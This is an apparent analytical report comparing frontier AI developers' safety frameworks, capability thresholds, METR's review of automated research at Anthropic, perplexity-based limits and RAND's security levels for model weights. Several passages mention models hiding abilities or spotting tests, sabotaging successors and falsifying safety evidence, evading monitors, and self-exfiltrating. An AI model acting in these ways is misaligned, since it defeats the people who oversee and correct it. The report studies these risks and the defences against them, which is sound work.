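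Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was far enough below a capability threshold. At OpenAI, the company's leaders decide on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group, so in both cases the people deciding work for the company that wants to release the model.

Ruling out an ability also assumes that the model is performing as well as it can. Developers now treat hidden abilities, which Critch and Krueger warned about, as a practical problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert abilities, and might recognize more often that they are being tested, than the company believes.

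### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's May 2025 decision about Claude Opus 4 shows how capability thresholds work in practice. At the time, the company sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. ARCHES had used the same area of regulation as an analogy. Anthropic had released every earlier Claude model under ASL-2, which included training the model to refuse dangerous requests about weapons.

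In one trial, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only internet access, and others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. According to the system card Anthropic published with the models, participants who used Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high on average as the internet-only group, and those who used the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high.

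The result did not prove that Opus 4 was dangerous, because having a good plan is much easier than building a working weapon. But Anthropic could no longer rule out the danger as confidently as it had for earlier models. The company released Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, and said it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the stronger protection.

To prevent misuse under ASL-3, Anthropic ran classifiers, separate AI systems that check conversations as they happen and block help with weapons. It paid outsiders to look for ways around the classifiers and let some trusted users bypass them. The standard also included tighter security for the model weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began this work before it was due because it expected models released soon after Claude Sonnet 3.7 to come closer to the threshold. Without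 that head start, Anthropic would have had to delay Opus 4 or release it with weaker protection.

In this case, uncertainty was enough to make the company act, as its policy required. The company also gave up fairly little, because Opus 4 went on sale the same day. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what a company would do if its safeguards were not ready and a competitor was about to release a similar model.

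### What has changed in the frameworks

#### Anthropic

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy with that situation in mind. The summary of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force when Opus 4 came out, described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, explains that this commitment originally included a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready.

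Version 3.0, of February 2026, divided the promise in two. One column of a table lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do. Another lists what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to do that on its own, but it makes some further commitments that apply if it is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

Anthropic's reason is that a pause by one careful developer might make the world less safe, because less careful developers would then set the pace. The argument is coherent, but any company that considers itself more careful than its rivals could make it, and that probably includes most of them. Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so it gave up an unconditional promise in order to address a future problem.

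The rewrite added two kinds of publication. Risk Reports explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and outside experts review some of these reports. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals, and the company publicly grades its progress on them. One goal was to find ways around its biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

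Anthropic also stopped basing its recommendations on ASLs. It now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models are safe enough. This is more flexible than a fixed list of safeguards, but it gives outsiders less to check. Anthropic concedes that people may disagree about what a good argument is.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, tracks three categories of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" threshold, which requires safeguards before release, and a "Critical" threshold, which also requires them during development. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Axios reported in August that the company would rewrite its safety rules.

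OpenAI's April 2025 revision moved persuasion out of the framework and loosened the conditions for release. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk" but would now consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI thus made some of its limits depend on competitors ten months before Anthropic did.

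*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a detailed critique, found the new version better organised and praised it for covering the risk that a misaligned model does harm inside the company before release. Its main criticism was that OpenAI does not state how confident it must be that its safeguards work, which makes it hard to show that OpenAI has broken a promise.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of tests and expert judgment. The reasoning is the same as for Opus 4, but the ability is far more advanced, and OpenAI told the public before release.

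#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, introduced "Tracked Capability Levels" in some domains, a higher security standard and a section on governance, and merged the misalignment and machine-learning research domains. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, considered the update an improvement overall, but called the governance section thin and found that the framework still relied on the company's own judgment.

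### Comparison with the three routes to prepotence

Each of ARCHES's three routes to prepotence has had a counterpart in the frameworks, but only technological autonomy has one at all three companies today.

| Ability in ARCHES | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technological autonomy | Threshold for automated research | Threshold for AI self-improvement | Thresholds for machine-learning research |
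| Replication speed | A trigger for ASL-3 in 2023; no threshold of its own now | A subject for research since 2025, with no threshold | Part of an "autonomy" domain in 2024; no domain of its own now |
| Social acumen | No threshold | Threshold removed in April 2025 | Threshold added in September 2025 |

#### Technological autonomy

The companies set their research thresholds below ARCHES's standard, which was to outperform the world's best experts combined. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all of its own research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up AI progress. The definition also mentions energy, robotics and weapons research, but for now Anthropic tests its models only on AI research. It considers AI research easier to assess and thinks automating it could quickly bring on every other danger.

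OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement applies to a superhuman research agent, or to AI that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. A system would reach these thresholds well before prepotence, which is sensible if, as ARCHES supposes, a system good enough at research could build a prepotent one.

#### Replication speed

Autonomous replication has become less prominent in developers' frameworks. Anthropic's original policy called for ASL-3 at early signs of it, but a later version made it only a checkpoint that called for more tests. Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework had an autonomy domain, as AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* records. The domain covered a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware.

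As ARCHES's comparison with a virus shows, a system can copy itself quickly without being good at research, so a threshold for automated research might never apply to it. Order 14110 had required companies to report any tests of self-replication, but that duty ended with the order.

#### Social acumen

OpenAI's first framework had the threshold closest to ARCHES. Its Critical level for persuasion, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. Such a model would have much of the ability needed to manipulate whole nations, the danger described in ARCHES.

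OpenAI removed persuasion because it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. The company would instead restrict political campaigning and lobbying in its terms of service and watch for abuse. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought persuasion should at least have remained a subject of research. Terms of service are also poorly suited to the case in ARCHES, in which the system itself manipulates people and no customer has agreed to anything.

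By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in high-stakes settings five months later. OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published to show how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework has headings for harmful manipulation and loss of control, both of which are on the European Commission's list of risks.

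#### Thresholds that ARCHES lacks

The most detailed thresholds concern biological and chemical weapons, which have no counterpart among the three abilities. Anthropic has two such thresholds. The lower one concerns people with basic training. The higher one concerns a well-funded team that could use a model instead of recruiting one of the few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise need to develop a new weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

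OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for cyberattacks. Anthropic's four thresholds do not include one, but the company still restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the model's cyber abilities.

Weapons thresholds deal with people who use AI to do harm. Anthropic's remaining threshold is closer to Critch and Krueger's concern about prepotence, meaning an AI system that nobody can stop. The threshold applies when people rely heavily on AI systems that could plausibly commit sabotage and so make a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic thinks this will first matter inside AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained and falsify the evidence about their safety.

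### Anthropic reaches the research threshold

The threshold for automated research stopped being hypothetical in November 2026. Anthropic considers an acceleration dramatic if it observes or expects AI abilities to improve at twice the earlier rate and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' gains in one. Anthropic's example starts with a year in which compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), which a developer progressing at double the rate would make in one year. If compute still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold that year, which would normally take three years.

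METR examined Anthropic's internal data, and its results appeared on 5 November. It found that abilities were improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a wide range of uncertainty, from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. In Anthropic's example, that range corresponds to a gain of between 17-fold and 729-fold in a year. The central estimate falls almost exactly on the threshold, so the evidence could support either answer on whether it has been crossed.

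People who saw similar evidence reached different conclusions about whether Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, argued from the public version of its findings that Anthropic had crossed it, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

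Anthropic announced its own decision in the prospectus for its planned share sale. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that an early version stated that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. An amendment on 10 November stated that the company had met it, based on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both can be true, because one judgment is about a model and the other about the company's research.

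Because the test uses the word "expect," a company can cross Anthropic's threshold before it has trained the model that would prove it has done so. This is the kind of early trigger Direction 26 was meant to provide. Like Direction 26, the test applies to a developer's capacity as a whole.

Anthropic's plan for this threshold, which has been triggered, consists of ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development work, systematic checks of how Claude behaves, better attacks on its own safeguards, and externally reviewed Risk Reports. It does not include a pause. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that warns of extreme risks from AI, condemned the company for racing towards AI that can improve itself.

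On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause goes beyond the plan, but a pause on release does not stop a company from using its models for its own research, and the threshold is meant to address the danger from that use.

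### Judgment and measurement

None of the thresholds in the three frameworks comes from the kind of general law that Direction 26 aimed to derive from games. Anthropic's factor of two, its fivefold limit on cost and OpenAI's fifth of the time are sensible round numbers that the companies chose. Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify in great detail in advance which tests will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. For biological weapons, the companies do measure how much a model helps people, but how much help is too much is still a judgment about what the public should tolerate.

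METR's study measures how fast an AI developer is improving, but it compares Anthropic in 2026 with Anthropic in earlier years, and Direction 26 requires a comparison with everyone else. A doubling might be manageable if governments and other institutions could adapt twice as fast, and dangerous if they could not. The frameworks contain no estimate of how fast society adapts.

#### A limit relative to people

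The closest attempt to set a limit relative to people came from OpenAI. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and that a developer would have to show its safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit.

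This is closer to ARCHES than any capability threshold, because it treats danger as a gap between AI and people. For a yardstick, Altman and Brockman back perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed eight days earlier. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. It comes from the pre-training loss, the "error" in the scaling laws:

loss = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the word that actually came next)

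perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most methods of building AI draw on intelligence that comes from learning to predict, so prediction is what to track. He published OpenAI's figures, although competitors could see from them where the company stood.

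A perplexity limit, unlike a compute threshold, still covers a model whose developer has found a way to train it with less compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter from METR who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason.

Perplexity, though, has no human reference point. In principle, one could come from experiments like those the mathematician Claude Shannon published in 1951, in which people guessed successive letters of English text. But it would not tell a regulator where the danger begins, because a model could predict text better than every person alive without being able to disempower anybody. Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit, but they suggested that it should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which perplexity does not measure.

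#### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead researcher behind the 2020 scaling laws, responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures in return and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

One is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. Kaplan compared OpenAI's models on a combined score of ability. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, give these figures:

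| Model | Pre-training loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. California's compute threshold has the opposite weakness, because it counts the compute used for reinforcement learning but doesn't account for gains in efficiency. A rule using both measures would leave fewer gaps than either alone.

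Kaplan's next objection is that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model, for instance by changing how it trains. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z gives a probability of zero to every word that contains it. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single "zebra" in the test text makes the perplexity infinite, even though the model could be extremely capable. That trick would be obvious, but detecting subtler ones would require expert auditors with access to the company's data and training methods.

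He also argued that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. This is the most serious of the three objections, because a company could comply honestly with the limit and still make its models more dangerous.

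Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, add that companies would keep improving their algorithms while the limit held, and would store up improvements they could not use. If the limit loosened, or somebody stole the improvements, progress could jump. ARCHES warned that groups would settle just below a published limit, but this stockpile is a separate danger that could grow even if everyone stayed far below the limit. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because even a temporary delay provides more time, but only if a reasonable third party judges compliance, and Pachocki had not named one.

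Kaplan suggests tracking three other things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These would give a fuller picture, but they bring back the problems that made perplexity attractive, since tests of ability go out of date and a capable model might hide its skill at evading monitors. They also don't measure society's ability to keep control. Direction 26's programme was meant to supply the missing link between a number that developers can measure and the point at which people lose control. The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic leaves that point to negotiation.

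### Who checks

ARCHES sorts activities into four classes, and the frameworks belong in the one where developers apply precautions themselves. Anthropic's former promise to pause somewhat resembled the strictest class, in which nobody may proceed, but it bound only Anthropic, which has since dropped it. Anthropic now writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for their systems' safety and whether that case is good enough. This arrangement would fall in ARCHES's class of activities under an outside regulator.

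Some outside checking already exists. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so California's attorney general can take action against those that break their commitments. The law may also discourage companies from promising much. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a section on input from external experts, and Google DeepMind commits to involving outside parties "where required or appropriate". For the automated-research threshold, Anthropic promises a review by at least one expert and disinterested outside party.

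METR's work at Anthropic is the most thorough example. Its staff saw a private version of the August Risk Report and much unpublished data, and they published a less reassuring conclusion than the company's. But Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster.

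The company's reason is a good one, and Critch and Krueger anticipated this conflict when they advised discretion about who should receive such research. It also means that outsiders who want to know how close Anthropic is to automating its own research have to rely on METR's judgment. METR had no power to act on its findings, whereas the auditor in Direction 26 was to work within a system of compulsory registration.

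## Security levels for model weights

A developer whose model reaches a capability threshold usually has to limit what customers can get from the model and also protect its weights. The limits depend on the weights staying secure, because classifiers that block requests for help with weapons run on the developer's own computers. A thief with the weights could run the model without the classifiers and train it a little more until it stopped refusing.

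### Why developers guard the weights

Later work on this problem takes much of its vocabulary from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). The report draws on written sources and interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and 6 government security specialists.

Training GPT-4 cost about $78 million, according to an estimate that RAND cites, and training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. Running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief with GPT-4's weights could have generated nearly 12 trillion words before spending as much as the developer spent on training. Besides the weights, the thief would need only computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the plan of its network), which an expert might work out from the weights.

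The weights of a large model take up terabytes and fit on a hard drive, and a developer cannot recall a copy once it leaks. RAND counts one certain case, and arguably a second, in which a leading model leaked irreversibly. In March 2023, somebody put the weights of Meta's LLaMA online about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral confirmed a leak and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases the developer had already given the weights to people outside the company.

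The best-known prosecution concerns trade secrets about Google's AI supercomputers, not model weights. In March 2024, the US Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing the secrets, and a jury convicted him in January 2026.

Weights are easier to guard than know-how. Many engineers need to know a network's architecture, and any of them can memorise it, but nobody can memorise terabytes of weights. Most people who work with weights also need only to use them, not read them, and RAND's defences rely heavily on this distinction.

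### Five classes of attacker and five levels

RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and defines one security level for each.

| Level | Attackers | What a system at this level should do | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, including many hobbyist hackers | Likely stop them | Access controls, access logs, encryption where practical |
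| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers making moderate, opportunistic efforts | Likely stop most of them | Weights kept only on servers, logs of all sensitive use, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | OC3: criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Likely stop them | Restricted interfaces to the weights, approval by several people, a programme against insider threats |
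| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Likely stop most of them | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption of weights during use |
| SL5 | OC5: the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Plausibly stop most of them | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

The classes describe operations, so one intelligence agency's work can fall into two of them. Its routine operations are OC4, and those against the few targets it wants most are OC5. RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5 than for the other levels.

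To match defences to security levels, RAND's experts scored 38 kinds of attack for each class of attacker, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). In general, a defence belongs in the lowest level where the attack it is meant to stop scored above 1 for that level's class. Eight kinds of attack scored 1 for the three weakest classes but higher for at least one stronger class, so a company worried only about criminals might never have considered them.

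Each score concerns a single operation, and RAND notes that the chance of a theft rises with the number of attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, then:

chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A defence that stops 95% of attempts has about a 64% chance of failing at least once in 20 attempts. States in OC4 can run more than 100 such operations a year, though against many targets.

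RAND's main answer to this problem is to require independent layers of defence, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an intruder had a 10% chance of getting past each layer, the chance of getting past all of them would be 1 in 100 at SL3, 1 in 10,000 at SL4 and 1 in 100 million at SL5. Real layers are rarely this independent, since the same administrator may control several, and a forgotten copy of the weights on another machine may have no layers protecting it.

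#### Fewer people, narrower interfaces, isolated machines

The simplest defence is to let fewer people access the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggests easing this conflict with an interface that lets staff run the model or experiment on it without being able to copy the weights. This matters most from SL3 upwards, because RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2.

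Even basic measures take time to spread. SL2 requires a developer to keep its weights on servers, but the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said AI researchers still sometimes keep them on laptops.

At SL4, developers start to use hardware to enforce rules that software could get wrong. One such rule limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights:

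time needed to copy the weights out = size of the weights ÷ permitted rate

Transferring two terabytes at one megabyte per second would take about 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. The same rate allows roughly 14 billion words of English a day. A research group would never reach that limit, but a company with 300 million daily users could send each of them fewer than 50 words a day. This may help explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about such limits. Some thought them cheap and very useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

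In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve and thought developers would probably need help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. SL4 and SL5 are therefore best read as informed judgments. RAND describes its lists as a starting point for security teams, not a standard to certify against.

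### What developers claim in 2026

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is easily confused with RAND's SL3. The ASL-3 safeguards, in use since May 2025, protect weights against attackers who do not work for a state. According to Anthropic, they include limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must authorize sensitive actions. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders as well. Anthropic (2026) records on its policy updates page that on 14 May 2025, about a week before it activated ASL-3, it changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders from the standard. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated" state-compromised insiders.

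Anthropic called this a minor revision, and it may have reflected what the company had always intended. But it narrowed the standard just before the company had to meet it, and as a result ASL-3 requires less protection than SL3 against the people best placed to take the weights.

A wider gap has since opened between the security Anthropic recommends and the security it claims to have. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic recommends that developers whose models can automate AI research have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". It announced in November that it had met that capability threshold, but it does not claim to have SL4 security. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it alone.

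Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) sets 1 July 2027 as the target date for a major hardening of the company's systems, and even then aims for only "a strong majority" of the improvements on its list. In February 2026 Anthropic described its weights as highly protected against most attackers. On 30 November, Amodei announced a six-week delay of the company's next frontier model, citing security progress as well as safety, and said that he might extend the delay in January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

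Google DeepMind used RAND's scale in its February 2025 framework, which recommended SL2 for models that could help with weapons and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. Like Anthropic's recommendations, these were for the whole field. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has its own list of security controls for models at its High threshold.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic removes details from the public roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers, and shows the full version only to its employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. The secrecy is sensible, but it means the public has to rely on each company's description of its own defences.

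### The draft standard for SL5

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) make a first attempt to turn RAND's highest security level into requirements that an engineer could build to. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that also involves security staff from AI companies, data centres and government. Contributors to the draft include OpenAI's head of information security, Anthropic's deputy head of information security and a former head of security at Google DeepMind, though they do not necessarily endorse the result.

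The draft describes the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge, who might spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation. It is meant mainly for a developer close to automating AI research, since a model that can improve its successors would be worth more to a rival than a customer-service model. The task force does not expect companies to adopt SL5 now, but it wants them to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach it within six months of deciding to. It therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

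In this design, most research and training would take place on a network with no outside connection, which could extend over several sites. The developer would keep the weights of its most sensitive models in "weight enclaves" inside that network, each within a single building. Only code that the developer had tested and signed could run in an enclave, and a physical limit on bandwidth would slow any theft if everything else failed. Staff would need the highest of five levels of vetting to enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, and a second person would have to be with them.

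The bandwidth limit would also hinder legitimate training across several sites, which requires constantly exchanging large amounts of data. Under the draft, developers would have to carry anything above the limit between enclaves on encrypted drives, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make such training infeasible. They ask for creative solutions. They also leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the state.

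Hardware is another obstacle, because an SL5 chip has to protect the weights even from an attacker who controls the rest of the computer or has physical access to the chip. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and commercial chip makers do not design their protections to withstand physical attack. New chip features take years, so AI developers have to negotiate for them now.

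In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October, it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but had done little work on physical security to match. The prototypes therefore show that Anthropic can run workloads on isolated networks, but not that it could keep out an OC5 attacker.

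RAND expected SL5 to need government help. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on model weights, proposes a US national programme covering hardware, software, personnel and facilities. Like the task force, he wants to create the option of SL5 without requiring anyone to use it yet.

### Security duties in law

California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. This covers both the theft that concerned RAND and the alteration that concerned Critch and Krueger. The law does not set a security level, so a developer complies by describing its security and then doing what it described.

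The reporting duty is weaker. Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign government could steal the weights of the most capable model in America without triggering that part of the law, and state officials might learn of the theft only after somebody was hurt. In its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a definition that would count theft, or deliberate and malicious modification, as an incident even if it caused no death or injury.

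The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk and for the physical infrastructure they run on. Developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 to help show that they comply. Signatories must set a security goal that names the attackers their defences should stop, including insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. This is close to SL3, although each developer writes its own goal. Signatories need not protect a model in this way if anyone can already download a more capable one. They must also report a serious security breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days of learning about it.

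The European rule therefore gives the AI Office early notice of a theft, while California's rule does not provide early notice. A regulator also needs to know about thefts to judge whether a threshold still works, because the people who have a stolen model may not be subject to any threshold.

### Comparison with Direction 28

Direction 28 and RAND's levels deal with neighbouring problems.

| | Direction 28 (2020) | RAND's levels (2024) |
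|---|---|---|
| What to protect | Source code and software | Model weights |
| What to prevent | Unauthorized modification and rebuilding | Theft, copying and imitation |
| Whom to guard against | Careless, indifferent or malicious people | Five classes, from hobbyists to states |
| How much protection | Effort in proportion to the risk | Five levels with a list of measures for each |

Critch and Krueger did not define security levels or classes of attacker, but they asked that security match the risk, which is the principle behind both. Without levels, neither a company nor an outsider can establish whether the company's effort is enough.

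The closest match is the second of Direction 28's three measures, under which engineers would work without read access to the full source code. RAND's restricted interfaces and the "researcher tools" without direct access to weights that Anthropic planned for ASL-3 in 2024 are also meant to let people work on a system without being able to take a copy. The SL5 draft takes this idea furthest by moving research experiments that AI models conduct out of the enclaves.

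Although Direction 28 is mainly about modification, this measure works by secrecy. An engineer who has never seen all of the code would find it hard to rebuild the system elsewhere, but could still use the approved tools to make a harmful change. Security specialists call protection against the first problem confidentiality and protection against the second integrity. RAND left integrity out of its scope, so a developer could reach a high security level and still fail to notice that an employee had given its model a hidden loyalty.

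Later work has begun to fill that gap. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that NIST, the US standards agency, write voluntary security standards that cover secret loyalties and unauthorized changes as well as theft. The SL5 draft includes integrity among its aims. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. The digital signatures it added to internal traffic while building the prototype have already caught one harmless fault. The company also plans to use AI to search its logs of critical development work for signs of tampering by January 2027. These projects are closer to Critch and Krueger's concern than RAND's levels are.

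The other two measures in Direction 28 have little to do with guarding weights. Obfuscation was for code that a developer shares with the public, and RAND sees no point in securing copies of a model that anyone can download. When a company keeps a model on its own servers, customers receive only the answers, which hides the model better than obfuscated code would. Critch and Krueger also wanted to monitor powerful hardware anywhere. RAND's rules apply only to the machines that hold the weights, and other policies, such as chip export controls, cover other hardware.

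Protecting weights cannot prevent rebuilding either. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND extended its method to the techniques behind AI progress and defined five more levels for them. This follow-up is closer to the wording of Direction 28, because these techniques exist partly in source code. They also exist in documents and in people's heads, and somebody can reveal one in a short conversation. Withholding code from engineers would therefore protect only some of what a rival needs. Rivals can also copy abilities through distillation, without the code or the weights. In September 2026, US agencies accused six China-based firms of doing this on a large scale (eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026)).

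ARCHES also describes a scenario in which a running copy of a system adopts its own release as a goal. The SL5 draft treats a model that tries to smuggle itself out as a kind of insider. Many of the defences against spies would also work against such a model, but the first version has none designed for it. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic includes weight security among the measures for blocking harmful actions by its own models.

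### Security and the concentration of power

Tight security also decides who controls a model. If only a few dozen vetted employees can reach the weights of a system that does the work of thousands of researchers, they and their managers have power that nobody else can match or easily examine. Outside researchers can study such a model only on the company's terms.

The SL5 draft borrows the rules that governments use for rooms holding classified information, but the company's own security chief, not the government, would certify the site. Staff would accept intensive monitoring and restrictions that continue after they leave. These are reasonable precautions against spies, but they could also discourage the whistleblowers on whom SB 53 partly relies.

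Defenders of strong security can answer that weak security would give the model to whoever had the best hackers, most likely a rival state, rather than spread power widely. A company that thinks a model should be public can publish the weights, a decision RAND leaves to an assessment of the risks. Auditors do not need a copy of the weights either, because they can test a model through the same kind of restricted interface that staff use. Anthropic has committed to placing independent evaluators inside the company, with more access than outside testers usually get, and is due to publish a proposal on government support for such work by 15 December 2026.

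Strong security can also restrict the people in charge. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, the industry adopt controls that would stop even the most privileged insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around the rules on how they may use the model. RAND's requirement that several people approve sensitive access has a similar effect.

The reply is convincing against the idea that poorly guarded weights would be fairer. It is less convincing about control within the company, because a chief executive who can replace the head of security can probably change the rules too. An outside body would need some say over the controls, as well as permission to look at the model.

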